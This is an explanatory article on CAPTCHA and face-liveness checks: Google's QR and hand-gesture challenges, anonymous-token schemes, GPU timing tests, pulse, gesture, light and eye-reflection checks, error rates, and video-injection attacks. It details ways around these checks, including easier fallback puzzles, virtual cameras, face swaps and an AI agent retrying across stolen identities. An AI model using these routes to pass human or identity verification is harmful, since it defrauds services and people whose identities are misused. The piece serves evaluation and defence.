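An attacker can press the same button to switch from the scan to a picture puzzle. If an agent always fails the scan but solves the puzzle nine times in ten, it still gets through nine times in ten. The scan adds no difficulty unless Google treats the switch as suspicious, which it may do but doesn't document. Google Cloud acknowledges that sophisticated automation or click farms (groups of low-paid workers who solve puzzles for others) can sometimes get around the visual and audio challenges, and gives this as a reason for the QR code. In 2024, researchers reported a 100% success rate against an older version of reCAPTCHA using ready-made image-recognition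 models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan*.

The audio route can be even easier. Site owners can set the visual puzzle to easy, medium or hard, but there is no medium audio puzzle, so a visitor who switches from a medium visual puzzle gets an easy audio one. One commenter on the Tom's Hardware article refreshed the page until the traffic-light puzzle came back, instead of using the buttons.

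In June 2026, Google tested another device challenge, which asks the visitor to turn on a camera and make a hand gesture, then extracts the positions of 21 points on the hand. Within days, testers passed it by feeding a still stock photograph through a virtual camera, without a live person, video or AI. The QR code is the better barrier because it requires a phone, which costs money, while a photograph of a hand is free. But as with the QR code, Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification* promises visual and audio challenges to people who can't make the gestures, so agents can still try those instead of either new challenge.

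Google could remove the puzzles. It would then have to turn away everyone who can't use an approved phone, including people with no smartphone.

### Unapproved phones and what Google can learn

The requirement for Play services drew little notice until May 2026, when a Reddit post pointed to the support page. Google hadn't mentioned it in the launch announcement. An archived copy of the support page from early October 2025 already listed it, with a slightly older minimum version, according to IT-Administrator's *reCAPTCHA per QR-Code und Google-Pflicht*. According to the German trade magazine, the requirement affects not only hobbyists who remove Google's software on principle but also people with Huawei phones that lack Play services. Such phones make up a considerable share of those in use in parts of Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa.

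Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) warned that a GrapheneOS phone would fail the check by default. This fits the developers' own report, because the phone comes without Play services and the owner has to install them. The GrapheneOS developers are more worried about computer users, because someone on Windows, Linux or OpenBSD could need a phone approved by Apple or Google to use a website that has nothing to do with either company. They also reject the security rationale, because Play Integrity refuses GrapheneOS but accepts phones that have had no security updates for ten years, although its strong label does require recent updates.

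GrapheneOS has an interest in rules that admit its system, but Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, makes a similar objection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that doesn't sell a rival product. He points out that the people this check could block often chose their version of Android to avoid trackers and advertising.

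To stop one phone from passing thousands of challenges, Google has to recognise that phone when it comes back, even if the browser on the computer is new each time. Kushnir argues that this harms privacy, because every completed challenge tells Google which device visited which site and when, including visits in a private browsing window. He is inferring this from the design, since Google hasn't described any such record. Friendly Captcha's *Google Cloud Fraud Defense*, from another competitor, is more cautious. It says Google's public documents don't fully explain which device signals Google collects, how long it keeps them or whether they could identify someone across sites.

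Kushnir and IT-Administrator also worry about phishing. People who get used to scanning codes to read a web page may scan a criminal's code too, and few could tell it from a legitimate one.

Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026) reported that Google and Apple had not publicly answered GrapheneOS by 10 May 2026. The fallback is in effect Google's answer to the exclusion objection. It protects people with unapproved phones, but it also lets bots avoid the scan. On privacy, Google Cloud promises to use reCAPTCHA data only to run and secure the service and not for personalised advertising. In April 2026 it also became a "data processor" for reCAPTCHA, a legal role in which the website's owner decides how to use visitors' personal data. These commitments don't show what a phone sends during a scan.

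### Earlier designs and anonymous tokens

Google's challenge has several predecessors. In 2021 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, let some visitors skip a puzzle by touching a USB security key. The key signed a statement with a certificate that many other keys shared, so the signature didn't identify the key's owner. As with the QR code, this provided evidence that the hardware was genuine and that something had touched it, though not necessarily a person.

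Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, removed the need for users to touch a device. An Apple device that passes attestation receives a limited batch of single-use tokens, and its browser sends one when a website requests it. The cryptography prevents the website from linking one visit to another. The limit applies when the device collects its tokens, so websites don't have to recognise the device afterwards, which solves much of the counting problem. The privacy holds only if the party that checks the device and the party that issues the tokens don't combine their information. Mozilla credits the system with showing that rate limits work, but objects that wider use would make web access depend on expensive hardware from a few manufacturers.

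Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal, which it abandoned in 2023, would have gone further by letting websites receive attestation of the browser as well as the operating system and device. Mozilla argues that if websites had accepted only approved browsers, building a new one would have become virtually impossible. Kushnir calls the QR challenge the same idea repackaged, and both do give Google a say over which hardware is acceptable. But the QR challenge checks a second device and provides no attestation of the browser on the computer, so it is less of a threat to new browsers, and an agent can drive the browser before and after the scan.

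Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), the newest design, aims to provide anonymous tokens like Apple's without requiring Apple's hardware. Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify announced it on 22 June 2026. Mozilla's premise is that websites mostly need to limit how much each visitor can do, and don't need to know whether the visitor is human. A limit works only if it is tied to something an attacker can't cheaply acquire in bulk. That could be a phone, but it could also be a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing.

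Suppose a visitor subscribes to a VPN, a service that hides her network address and often gets her blocked as a suspected bot. The VPN company gives her browser a few tokens called endorsements. When she visits a ticket shop, the browser exchanges one for a credential with a hidden counter. The shop can raise the counter if she behaves well and lower it if she doesn't, but it can only check whether the counter is above the required level. The shop also learns that a company it trusts endorsed her, but not which one.

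That secrecy makes the limit harder to enforce. Since the shop can't distinguish a token backed by a costly subscription from one backed by a free account, it has to give both the same initial access, based on how far it trusts the weakest company on its list. If a company hands out endorsements carelessly, the shop can't tell which one it is. Mozilla proposes calculating a score for each company from encrypted reports, and the totals would reveal bad companies without identifying individual visitors.

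An agent can carry its user's credentials under this scheme, and the user is then responsible for its behaviour. A company that runs agents could also endorse them, and each site could decide whether to accept the endorsement. An agent with no endorsement could still get a first credential by solving a CAPTCHA, because Mozilla keeps the existing methods for visitors who have no other option. The CAPTCHA is no harder for a bot than it is elsewhere, but the counter limits how much access the bot gets from each solution.

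Prosopo, another seller of bot detection, reasonably points out in *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* that a site must still decide what to do with visitors without a token. These will include hostile bots and, as long as Apple stays out of the project, Safari users. Prosopo also lists Linux computers among the machines that can't get a token because they can't attest to their hardware. This objection fits Apple's tokens better than Mozilla's design, which would accept a subscription instead of hardware attestation.

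PACT is still a proposal, and its designers have yet to settle many details. In August 2026 Microsoft began testing a setting in an early version of its Edge browser that lets people who recently solved a CAPTCHA on one participating site skip one on another. Prosopo sees the same pattern in this setting as in PACT, although the report of the test doesn't name PACT.

### Recognising graphics hardware by its timing

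A website might also check for real hardware without asking for a signature or a second device. Most laptops and phones have a graphics processor, while automated browsers in data centres often imitate one in software, which is slower. *Rendering on Real Silicon* (Noever and McKee, July 2026) tested whether a web page could detect the difference.

The researchers' page makes the browser draw the same demanding image many times and records how long each frame takes. It reads back part of each finished image so that the timing can't end before the processor has finished drawing. Volunteers opened the page in ordinary browsers, and the researchers sent automated browsers to the same address. Some automated browsers used imitation graphics, while others used a real graphics processor but ran "headless" (without a visible window).

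| Group | Sessions | Different processors or software substitutes | Average time per frame | Average change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26 | 13 | 5.09 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Automated, imitation graphics | 273 | 4 | 26.28 ms | 2.03 ms |
| Automated, real graphics, headless | 20 | 2 | 8.25 ms | 0.91 ms |

Imitation graphics were about five times slower, a large enough gap to help identify them. Average speed couldn't separate headless browsers on real hardware from human sessions because their ranges overlapped. Noever and McKee then limited the comparison to Intel graphics and one browser engine, with 14 human sessions and 20 headless ones. Timing varied 2.6 times as much from one frame to the next in the headless sessions, probably because a visible window has to keep pace with the screen's refresh cycle, which evens out the timing.

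The paper reports separations of 75% to 106% on its three best measures. These are the differences between the two groups divided by their average, and they don't directly measure how many bots the test would catch. Noever and McKee say they don't yet have a classifier with measured error rates, so both the APCER and the BPCER are unknown. All the headless sessions came from two graphics processors, and some of the difference may be specific to those machines. Faster processors from other makers might make the difference too small for a browser's clock to detect, especially as some browsers deliberately make their clocks less precise to protect privacy.

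Noever and McKee are more confident about everyday bots, and conclude that a drawing test would filter out almost all real automated traffic. In a separate 12-hour test, a new web server received 207 unsolicited requests, 86% of them automated, and none reached a page that asked the browser to draw anything. But most of those visitors were looking for exposed passwords and configuration files. An agent opening an account has to load and operate the page as a customer would, so this sample provides little evidence about such agents.

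The measurements are also unsigned. The visitor's own browser takes the timings and sends them to the server, and Noever and McKee accept that an attacker could add artificial irregularities to resemble a person's browser, or pay for real hardware. An agent working in an ordinary browser window on its owner's laptop would need to do neither, because it would use the same graphics processor and screen as the owner. The experiment gives no reason to expect different timings.

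## How liveness checks tell a face from a copy

None of these web challenges establishes that a person is present. To check for one, a service usually asks for a selfie or a short video and runs a liveness check on it. A passive check analyses the image or video and requires nothing else from the customer. An active check sets a challenge, such as a head turn or a flash of coloured light, and looks for the right response.

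Passive checks and random challenges differ mainly in how much time they give a forger. A forger preparing for a passive check can spend a week on a fake and throw away the bad versions. With a random challenge, the forger has only seconds, or in some designs milliseconds, to produce the part of the fake that responds to it.

### Clues in an ordinary selfie

Some passive checks examine texture, because the tiny dots of a printed photograph and the pixels of a screen lose some of the fine detail in skin. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Face Flashing*, reviewed early versions of these checks and found that a high-resolution print could get past them, blur and noise made them unreliable, and they didn't work against screens.

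The software has improved since then. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)*, tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers for NIST. Several developers' software was good at detecting printed photographs, replayed images and flexible silicone masks, but some other types of attack produced high error rates in every algorithm. Descriptions of all the attacks were public, so developers could have prepared for them. To pass a texture check, a forger needs a copy whose surface looks like skin at the camera's resolution, but video that never passed through a lens has no paper or glass for the check to detect.

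Other checks test for depth. When a person turns her head, her nose moves sideways across the picture and hides part of one cheek, whereas a photograph turned the same way just gets narrower. Software can measure depth with two cameras or estimate it from one. Tang and colleagues describe an early two-camera system that was almost 100% accurate but needed expensive equipment, and a one-camera method that did badly with people who wore glasses. Later systems use neural networks to estimate how far away each part of the face is.

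To pass a depth check, a forger needs something with the contours of a face, such as a mask or a computer model of a head, but a mask's shape can still give it away. *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image* (2025) describes an early test in which software told 3D masks from faces with an average error rate of 1.27% using depth images and 0.95% using colour images. The test used a single set of masks, so its results are weak evidence of how well the software would detect better ones.

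Reflections are a third clue. Skin scatters light, while glass and glossy paper produce bright patches of glare. Tang and colleagues had people hold a phone about 20 cm from their faces, and at that distance a second screen produced strong glare even under a matt film. The eyes can also reveal a generated picture, because both face the same lamps and windows and should have matching highlights. However, Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022) warn in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* that such checks, which work on sharp still images, may fail on video calls.

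### Looking for a pulse

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and slightly changes its colour. The change is too faint to see, but software can detect it by averaging the colour of the face in each video frame and looking for a regular rhythm. A photograph doesn't show this rhythm, and a mask hides the wearer's.

The pulse signal is easy to lose. *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection* (2025) lists room lighting, the recording equipment and small facial movements among the things that disturb it. A five-second selfie video also provides little to measure, since it captures only five heartbeats at 60 beats a minute.

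Researchers later applied the idea to deepfakes, reasoning that a synthetic face has no blood. In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq (2026) used fakes from 22 forgery methods to test what such detectors respond to. He reports the results as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine video. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

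The fairest test uses fake videos made by animating a single photograph to match a soundtrack, because a photograph contains no pulse that could carry over into the fake. A crude measure of colour changes in the face separated these fakes from real videos almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, while a program designed to extract a pulse reached only 0.869. The pulse program should have scored higher if detection depended on heartbeats, so the colour measure was probably picking up some other difference.

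Harraq then measured the background instead of the face, and the AUC was still 0.998. The useful signal was mostly a flicker faster than any heartbeat, and it disappeared when he shuffled the frames. To find its source, he regenerated 199 real videos from their own frames. Animating a face from one frame added the flicker, but reconstructing each frame separately added almost none. The detectors were therefore mainly detecting a side effect of turning a still picture into a video.

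The flicker is still evidence of forgery, but a forger can remove it without imitating a heartbeat. When Harraq filtered the fastest colour changes out of the measured signals, the detector classified 97% of the fakes as real. Adding an artificial pulse instead raised the share of fakes that passed only from 2.0% to 2.5%.

Face swaps are a greater concern for active checks, because a live performer can follow the instructions. The dedicated pulse reader had an AUC of 0.509 on face swaps, about the same as guessing. Harraq cites earlier work showing that a face swap can inherit a valid pulse from the underlying video. In that case, the pulse check correctly detects a living person, but that person is the performer, not the one whose face appears on screen.

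Detectors that measured facial colour changes and were trained on one collection of videos also labelled more than 99% of the real videos in another collection as fake. A bank that installed such a detector could turn away nearly every customer. A pulse check may still catch a printed photograph, its original purpose, but these results are a reason to distrust claims that a product detects deepfakes by their missing heartbeat.

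### Gestures on request

The most familiar active check requires the customer to blink, smile or turn her head. A living person can follow the instruction, but a photograph can't move, and an old recording is unlikely to contain the right movements in the right order. A forger has a few seconds to produce those movements.

Tang and colleagues point out that people respond slowly to instructions to move, and that their response times vary a lot. A computer may be able to synthesise the movement faster than a genuine customer can perform it, so a service can't rely on slow responses to identify fakes.

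A face check that requires movement can still be fooled by a face on a screen. In July 2025, when the UK's Online Safety Act began to require age checks on sites with adult content, some users passed by pointing a phone at a character from the video game *Death Stranding* on another screen. PC Gamer tested this on the chat service Discord and found that it worked. Discord's check required movements such as closing the mouth, but players can change the character's expression in the game, as GamesRadar+ explains. Reddit's check, from a different supplier, required head movements and also accepted the character, according to The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2*, which cites The Verge.

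These checks estimated age and didn't compare the face with a document, so the character only had to look like an adult. The liveness check still clearly failed. Random instructions defend against a recording, but a player can make a game character follow them. Detecting the screen should have been possible, since Ngan and colleagues had found two years earlier that several developers could do this well. Discord also promised that the video selfie would never leave the user's phone, which protected privacy but meant that no server could examine the video for signs of a screen.

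### Testing gestures against live face swaps

A performer using a face swap can also follow instructions, but gestures can still help if they make the swap harder to render. For example, a swapped face may blur at the edges when the performer turns sideways, or smear when a hand passes in front of it. The gesture then helps mainly by exposing errors that a passive detector can find.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal*, the October 2026 study of random gestures, tested which ones do this. Six volunteers each recorded 6 genuine sessions and 12 with a face swap, for a total of 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks. The researchers used two public face-swap tools and 24 false identities, matched to the volunteers by gender and ethnic group to make the swaps convincing. They fed the altered video in through a virtual camera.

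Each session began with two seconds of holding still, followed by five to nine gestures in random order. An existing deepfake detector, not trained on either tool's output, scored the video throughout. Its AUC was 0.878 for the still segment and 0.988 for the average over all the gestures.

Some of that gain may come from having more video to average, since most sessions contained six gestures and only one still segment. When the researchers scored the gestures separately, no category reached 0.95:

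| Requested action | AUC, first tool | AUC, second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Do two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Detection scores against both tools were higher when volunteers moved their heads than when they held still, and facial expressions barely helped. But with only six volunteers, all of these improvements could be due to chance. The clearest difference was that the second tool's fakes were harder to detect when volunteers covered part of their face than when they held still.

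The second tool was running with a feature that keeps objects such as hands in front of the swapped face. This probably explains the result, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with the feature off. Earlier research had found that covering the face worked well as a challenge against 2022 tools. A service that chose its gestures from that research and never retested them could now be asking for a gesture that helps the forger.

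The fakes were also slower. Genuine sessions typically took 3.1 seconds to satisfy the gesture-checking software, compared with 4.0 seconds for the first tool and 3.6 for the second. Attacks took longer for all six volunteers, by between 0.2 and 1.6 seconds. The average delay in a session had an AUC of 0.732, so it would be a poor test by itself, and a strict time limit would turn away many slow but genuine customers. Delay was most informative when people covered part of the face (AUC 0.800), where the picture evidence against the second tool was weakest, so a service could gain something by using both delay and picture evidence.

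These delays include the time the computer took to generate the swap and pass it through the virtual camera, so faster equipment might reduce them. The researchers also left out sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were. If those were mostly attacks, the complete system stopped more fakes than the results show.

That system combined several scores and required the user to complete every gesture. It accepted 2 of 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). One more accepted attack would have raised the APCER to 4.2%. The volunteers also all came from one broad ethnic group and sat in daylight in one of three rooms, and the researchers set the system's thresholds using recordings of only one person. The study is good evidence that gestures need testing against current tools, but a bank can't use it to predict error rates.

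### Coloured light from the screen

A face reflects light much faster than its muscles can respond to a prompt. In a check like Tang and colleagues' *Face Flashing*, the phone's screen flashes random colours while its camera records the light reflected from the customer's face. For this step, the customer only has to stay in the frame, although the full design also requires a facial expression.

The check works because skin reflects light with no delay a phone could measure, and because a nose, cheeks and eye sockets reflect it in a different pattern from a flat sheet. A forger has to recognise each flashed colour, work out how it would fall on the false face and display the result before the camera finishes recording the picture. Guessing the sequence is very unlikely to work, since ten flashes in eight colours allow about 1.07 billion possibilities.

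Ordinary screens redraw line by line, and ordinary cameras record each picture strip by strip. The prototype uses this to detect very small delays. It shows a band of a different colour at a random height on the screen and uses the time the band appeared to work out which strip the camera was recording at that moment. It then estimates the band's height from the light in that strip. If the light came from a fake that reacted late, the estimate is wrong.

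Suppose a camera takes 60 pictures a second and a forger holds up a fast screen that redraws 240 times a second. Even if the forger's computer recognises the band instantly, it could have to wait 4.2 milliseconds for the next redraw. The camera takes up to 16.7 milliseconds to record a picture, so in that time it could record a quarter of the picture without the fake response.

In 2018, Tang and colleagues measured an overall accuracy of 98.8% for a prototype, falling to 97.3% in the worst conditions tested. The accuracy figure counts both accepted fakes and rejected customers as errors. The researchers acknowledge that a forger with a high-speed camera, a powerful computer and a specialised screen could beat the check, and they present it as a way to make an attack expensive.

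The same flashes can also measure the face's shape. *Deep Learning meets Liveness Detection* (2021) describes a later system, Aurora Guard, that recovers a depth map from a random sequence of light and also checks the sequence itself. However, Guo and colleagues consider subtle changes in screen lighting unreliable because room lighting and even make-up can affect them.

A more basic limitation is that *Face Flashing* depends on a device the attacker doesn't control. Someone who controls the phone could learn the colours in advance and have time to prepare the right response. Tang and colleagues think it is reasonable to trust the camera in a cash machine or a door lock, but not the one in a customer's phone unless special hardware protects it. A bank that uses coloured light in a selfie check therefore also needs something like device attestation.

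### Shapes reflected in the eye

The cornea, the front of the eye, works like a small curved mirror, so a triangle shown on a screen should appear as a tiny reflection in the eyes of whoever is looking at it. To use this as a liveness check, a service shows random shapes in a random order and checks that the reflections match. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, presented this as a promising defence at a 2026 conference of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards.

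A deepfake then has to include a plausible reflection and change it in real time without knowing which shape comes next. Schuckers said this "really raises the bar" and described it as one of many methods that appear effective, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). The article gives no error rates for the method.

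Guo and colleagues tested the principle in video calls in 2022. Real eyes reflected the shapes clearly enough for software to match them. Fakes from two real-time tools had almost no correlation with the shapes, because the tools didn't reproduce light from the surroundings. The recordings came from only two people, and the software needed four seconds to process each frame.

The reflection is also very small. Guo and colleagues estimate that it covers about 256 pixels, a 16-by-16 square, when the laptop is 30 cm away and the camera records 720 lines. By their formula, the square shrinks to about 4 by 4 at 60 cm, where a triangle would hardly look different from a circle. A check that relies on the reflection therefore suits a selfie, where people hold the phone close, better than a video call. A phone's camera may also be sharper than the one in this estimate, although a phone's screen is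 smaller than a laptop's.

The 2022 fakes failed because their software did not reproduce the reflection. Drawing a small shape on each eye is not difficult, and Guo and colleagues warn that a forger who could predict the shape might add it with very little delay. They recommend random and more complex patterns, such as the date and time of the meeting, though fine text would be hard to read in so few pixels. Once forgers start adding reflections, the check's strength will depend mostly on how quickly they can reproduce a new shape.

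In *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification*, Kably (2026) examines how much delay such a check could tolerate. In his design, a dot moves unpredictably around the screen while its brightness changes. The eye begins to follow a moving target after roughly 80 to 150 milliseconds, and the pupil begins to shrink about 230 to 357 milliseconds after the light gets brighter. People can't choose these delays, which vary far less than the time someone takes to obey an instruction. A forger has to reproduce both responses with the right timing.

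Kably simulated this with 10,000 trials for each type of attack. When the software needed an extra 50 milliseconds to generate the fake, the AUC was about 0.95. Using more challenges made a shorter delay easier to detect. At 25 milliseconds, the AUC rose from 0.717 for one challenge to 0.966 for the average of ten. With no extra delay, detection was no better than guessing, however many challenges the simulation used.

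The experiment was a simulation and measured no one's eyes. It assumes how much people vary and treats the delay in each round as independent, though the delays from a real forger's computer might not be. The design needs a fast infrared sensor, and it doesn't stop a relay, because a living person elsewhere could watch the moving dot and supply genuine eye movements.

A related method for video calls needs no special target. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) estimate where on the caller's screen the face in the video is looking and use this to check for deepfakes.

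### Error rates and repeated attempts

To compare these checks, a service needs both of the error rates that tests report:

APCER = accepted attacks of one type ÷ all attacks of that type

BPCER = rejected genuine attempts ÷ all genuine attempts

Neither formula includes how common attacks are, although their frequency makes a large difference in practice. Suppose a hypothetical bank has 100,000 sessions, 1% of which are attacks of the same type, and its check has an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 2%.

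| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Genuine attempts | 97,020 | 1,980 | 99,000 |

The check stops 95% of the attacks, but about two-thirds of the people it rejects are genuine customers. The bank can't treat a rejection as proof of fraud, so it will probably let people try again.

Allowing a second attempt greatly reduces the number of genuine customers who are rejected. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the check rejects a genuine customer twice is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, which is about 40 of 99,000 customers. But attackers can retry too. With five independent attempts, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If all 1,000 attackers make five attempts, about 226 get in, compared with 50 if they make one attempt each.

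An AI agent would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts. If it spreads them across stolen identities, a limit per account won't stop it, and the bank needs another way to tell that the attempts come from the same attacker, such as recognising the device.

These figures are too high for an attacker who keeps repeating one bad fake, but they may be too low for an attacker who learns, such as an agent that changes its fake after each rejection. ISO/IEC's testing standard, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), warns that a tester with more practice or knowledge can achieve a higher APCER with the same type of attack. It treats any APCER above zero only as proof that the attack can succeed.

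The standard calculates APCER separately for each type of attack because an average can hide a serious weakness. In its example, ten types are each presented 100 times. One system detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so its average detection rate is 90%. Another detects 85% of the attacks of each type. Despite the first system's better average, an agent that tries each type once will find the undetected one within ten attempts and can then use it every time. Against the second system, each attempt has a 15% chance of success. The first system is the better choice only if the service can block the tenth type another way.

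The fakes in a test also have to resemble their targets closely. Biometric Update reports that Schuckers's laboratory compared face-swap apps after finding that most of the fakes in existing benchmark datasets didn't match the person they were supposed to imitate. One app's output matched its target in every frame, while another's looked convincing at a glance but couldn't follow the subject's movements and matched in none. When a liveness check catches the second kind, the test counts it as a success, even though the comparison with the licence photograph would probably have rejected the fake anyway. ISO/IEC suggest assuming that the attacker always uses the best copy available, which gives a more useful figure for a service whose attackers can discard failed copies.

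## How injected video bypasses the camera

When a phone films a photograph or a screen, it takes a picture of a picture, and the resulting glare and lost detail reveal the forgery. Filming a screen can also produce moiré, a rippled pattern that appears where the screen's grid of pixels overlaps the camera's. An injection attack skips this second filming. *Virtual Assistant* (2026), an article from the security-testing firm IOActive, points out that the service receives an exact copy of the forger's file. A liveness check that relies on those clues therefore finds nothing wrong.

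Other clues depend on what the video shows, which may be a real person. Suppose a thief has a selfie video that a woman recorded for another bank last year. Her skin has the right texture, her nose has depth and her face matches her licence. A passive check could measure all of this correctly and still accept a customer who isn't there. Chris Allgrove, co-founder of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics, says in Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance* that proving a user is alive is no longer enough. A service also has to establish that the user was present when the camera recorded the video and that nobody has tampered with the data stream.

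### Route and content

*Virtual camera detection* describes two attacks that use a virtual camera. One sends prepared pictures or video of the legitimate user. In the other, a real camera films the impostor, and software swaps the face before the service receives the video. Only the face swap can follow random instructions. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) distinguishes the face-swapping tools that make the video from the camera injection tools that deliver it.

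Persona (2026), an identity-verification company, sorted about 27 million selfies by how they reached the check and what they showed. All of them had failed its customers' checks in early 2026 for fraud-related reasons.

| Route | No AI-generated content | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20.0%) |
| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

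About three-quarters of the injected selfies contained no AI-generated content, so software that looks for signs of AI generation can't catch them. Persona suggests that attackers chose real videos to avoid checks for synthetic faces. It says many of the people in them were tricked into sharing a selfie or took payment without fully understanding what it was for. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, a report from another vendor, also finds that a significant share of injected material is genuine.

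Persona's sample leaves out fakes that passed. If injected videos of real people are harder to catch than printed photographs, they make up a larger share of successful attacks than of failed ones. Persona also counts each retry, and it says some fraud rings launch hundreds of thousands of attempts with bots. This may partly explain why Liminal and Unico found injection more common than physical presentation. The vendors' figures differ too much to show which route is more common.

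### Three entry points and six methods

At a FIDO Alliance conference in 2026, Allgrove named three places where false data can enter, according to Biometric Update: the camera feed, the app or device itself, and the path between the app and the remote system that makes the decision. He also divided the attacks into six methods:

- Software virtual camera: a program poses as a camera.
- Hardware virtual camera: a physical gadget does the same.
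- External capture card: a device for bringing in video from other equipment supplies a prepared signal in place of a camera's.
- Emulator: a computer imitates the whole phone.
- Function hooking: altered code intercepts the app's request for a picture and returns a different one.
- Man-in-the-middle attack: the attacker replaces the picture while it travels from the app to the server.

The first four methods use a fake or modified capture device. Hooking and man-in-the-middle attacks can use a real phone and camera, because the attacker discards what the camera recorded.

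Entrust lists four methods, including sending a file straight to the service's servers, which Haider also described but Allgrove's list doesn't name. Vendors disagree about whether they are responsible for such attacks. Allgrove said that some consider the data outside their responsibility once the app has processed it, so a bank could buy a good camera check and still have nobody monitoring the data after that point.

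### What a web page and a phone app can observe

A web page receives video from the browser, which takes it from whatever the computer presents as a camera. The page can examine the video and some of what the browser reports about the camera, but it generally can't get signed evidence about the computer. Finding a virtual camera doesn't prove fraud, since people also use them for streaming and video meetings.

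A phone app can ask for device attestation, look for signs that the owner has jailbroken the phone (removed its built-in restrictions), and read the motion sensors. A virtual camera is also harder to set up on a phone than on a computer. Sellers of fraud tools offer to jailbreak the phone so it can run a virtual camera, or to hack the bank's app so it opens one, according to Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks*. Partly for these reasons, IOActive recommends that services accept identity checks only from mobile devices.

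Figures from Smile ID, a verification company that works mainly in Africa, fit this advice. Its press release *From ‘Selfies to Signals’* (2026) reports that signals from the code it supplies for customers' mobile apps triggered nearly 90% of its fraud blocks in 2025, up from 68% in 2024. But the share would also have risen if more customers had moved from web pages to apps, so it doesn't show how many attacks an app stops that a web page would miss.

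### Demonstrations in 2026

In demonstrations published on 2 April, IOActive used virtual devices against three kinds of liveness check. It sent a prerecorded video to a face check, an image of an identity card to a document check and an audio recording to a voice check. IOActive reports that it bypassed all three. It doesn't name the services or say how many attempts failed, so the demonstrations show that the method can work but not how often.

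On 23 July, Google introduced a selfie video that people can record in advance and use later to recover an account. Khambholia (2026), in *Red-teaming Google’s new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough*, describes how a team at Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, tried to register a false face. A team member made the head movements that Google requested while software replaced the person's face with someone else's. Google accepted the altered video both times the team tried.

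Two attempts are too few to show how reliable the method is. If it worked only 30% of the time, it would still succeed twice in a row 9% of the time. The team used one kind of laptop and a desktop browser, so the result doesn't show how Google's check would perform on a phone. The task was also easier than opening a bank account, because Google was recording its first video of the user and the false face didn't have to match a licence. Khambholia says the team hasn't shown that anyone could later recover an account with such a face. Still, the result is good evidence that a person can pass a movement test while the service receives video of a different face.

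Okunytė's *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Cybernews, 26 August 2026) describes software that feeds false images to apps from inside a phone. The toolkit can send an app saved photographs, a recorded video or a remotely controlled stream, according to ID Tech's *Researchers Detail an Android Toolkit That Feeds Fake Video* (2026). It handles the two cameras separately, so the rear one can appear to photograph a licence while the front one appears to film a face. It can also change what the phone reports about its model, location and security state.

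The toolkit needs an unlocked, rooted phone with extensive changes to its system. Cybernews found no evidence that any verification company had accepted a false identity through it, and said that few people may have downloaded or used it. The toolkit is therefore evidence that someone has built and assembled the parts. Its files included materials for faking attestation, some of them related to the factory keys that leak from phone makers. ID Tech doesn't report whether any of those keys still worked.

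Evidence on a wider range of products came in November. Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo spent eight months testing eight Android banking and finance apps and five code packages that supply such apps with face checks. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) reports that they got past every one by at least one method. That makes it unlikely that IOActive just found an unusually weak target. But "at least one method" could mean a bypass that works once in fifty attempts or every time, and Laskov's short summary doesn't specify how many methods were injections.

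### Criminal use and the vendors' counts

The largest reported success involves a group that police in Jiaozhou, in China's Shandong province, say they broke up. Police say the group bought names, identity numbers and photographs for less than two dollars a person, used AI to turn the photographs into videos of people blinking and moving their heads, and fed the videos to social media and short-video apps through virtual cameras. It allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026). These allegations don't involve banks, but if the number is roughly right, the apps' checks accepted animated photographs tens of thousands of times.

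There is less evidence about how often this kind of bank fraud succeeds. MIT Technology Review examined 22 Telegram channels and groups that sold ways around identity checks. The sellers named large banks and a cryptocurrency exchange among their targets, but they have reason to exaggerate. Biometric Update notes that success rates are hard to gauge because a bank may not know that a fake got through, or may not report it until later.

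Most of the other figures come from companies that sell protection against injection attacks. The best known is from iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026), which reports a 1,151% increase in attacks on iOS devices from the second half of 2024 to the second half of 2025. The increase for the whole year was 741%. Biometric Update wrongly repeated the larger number as the increase in all injection attacks over the last year.

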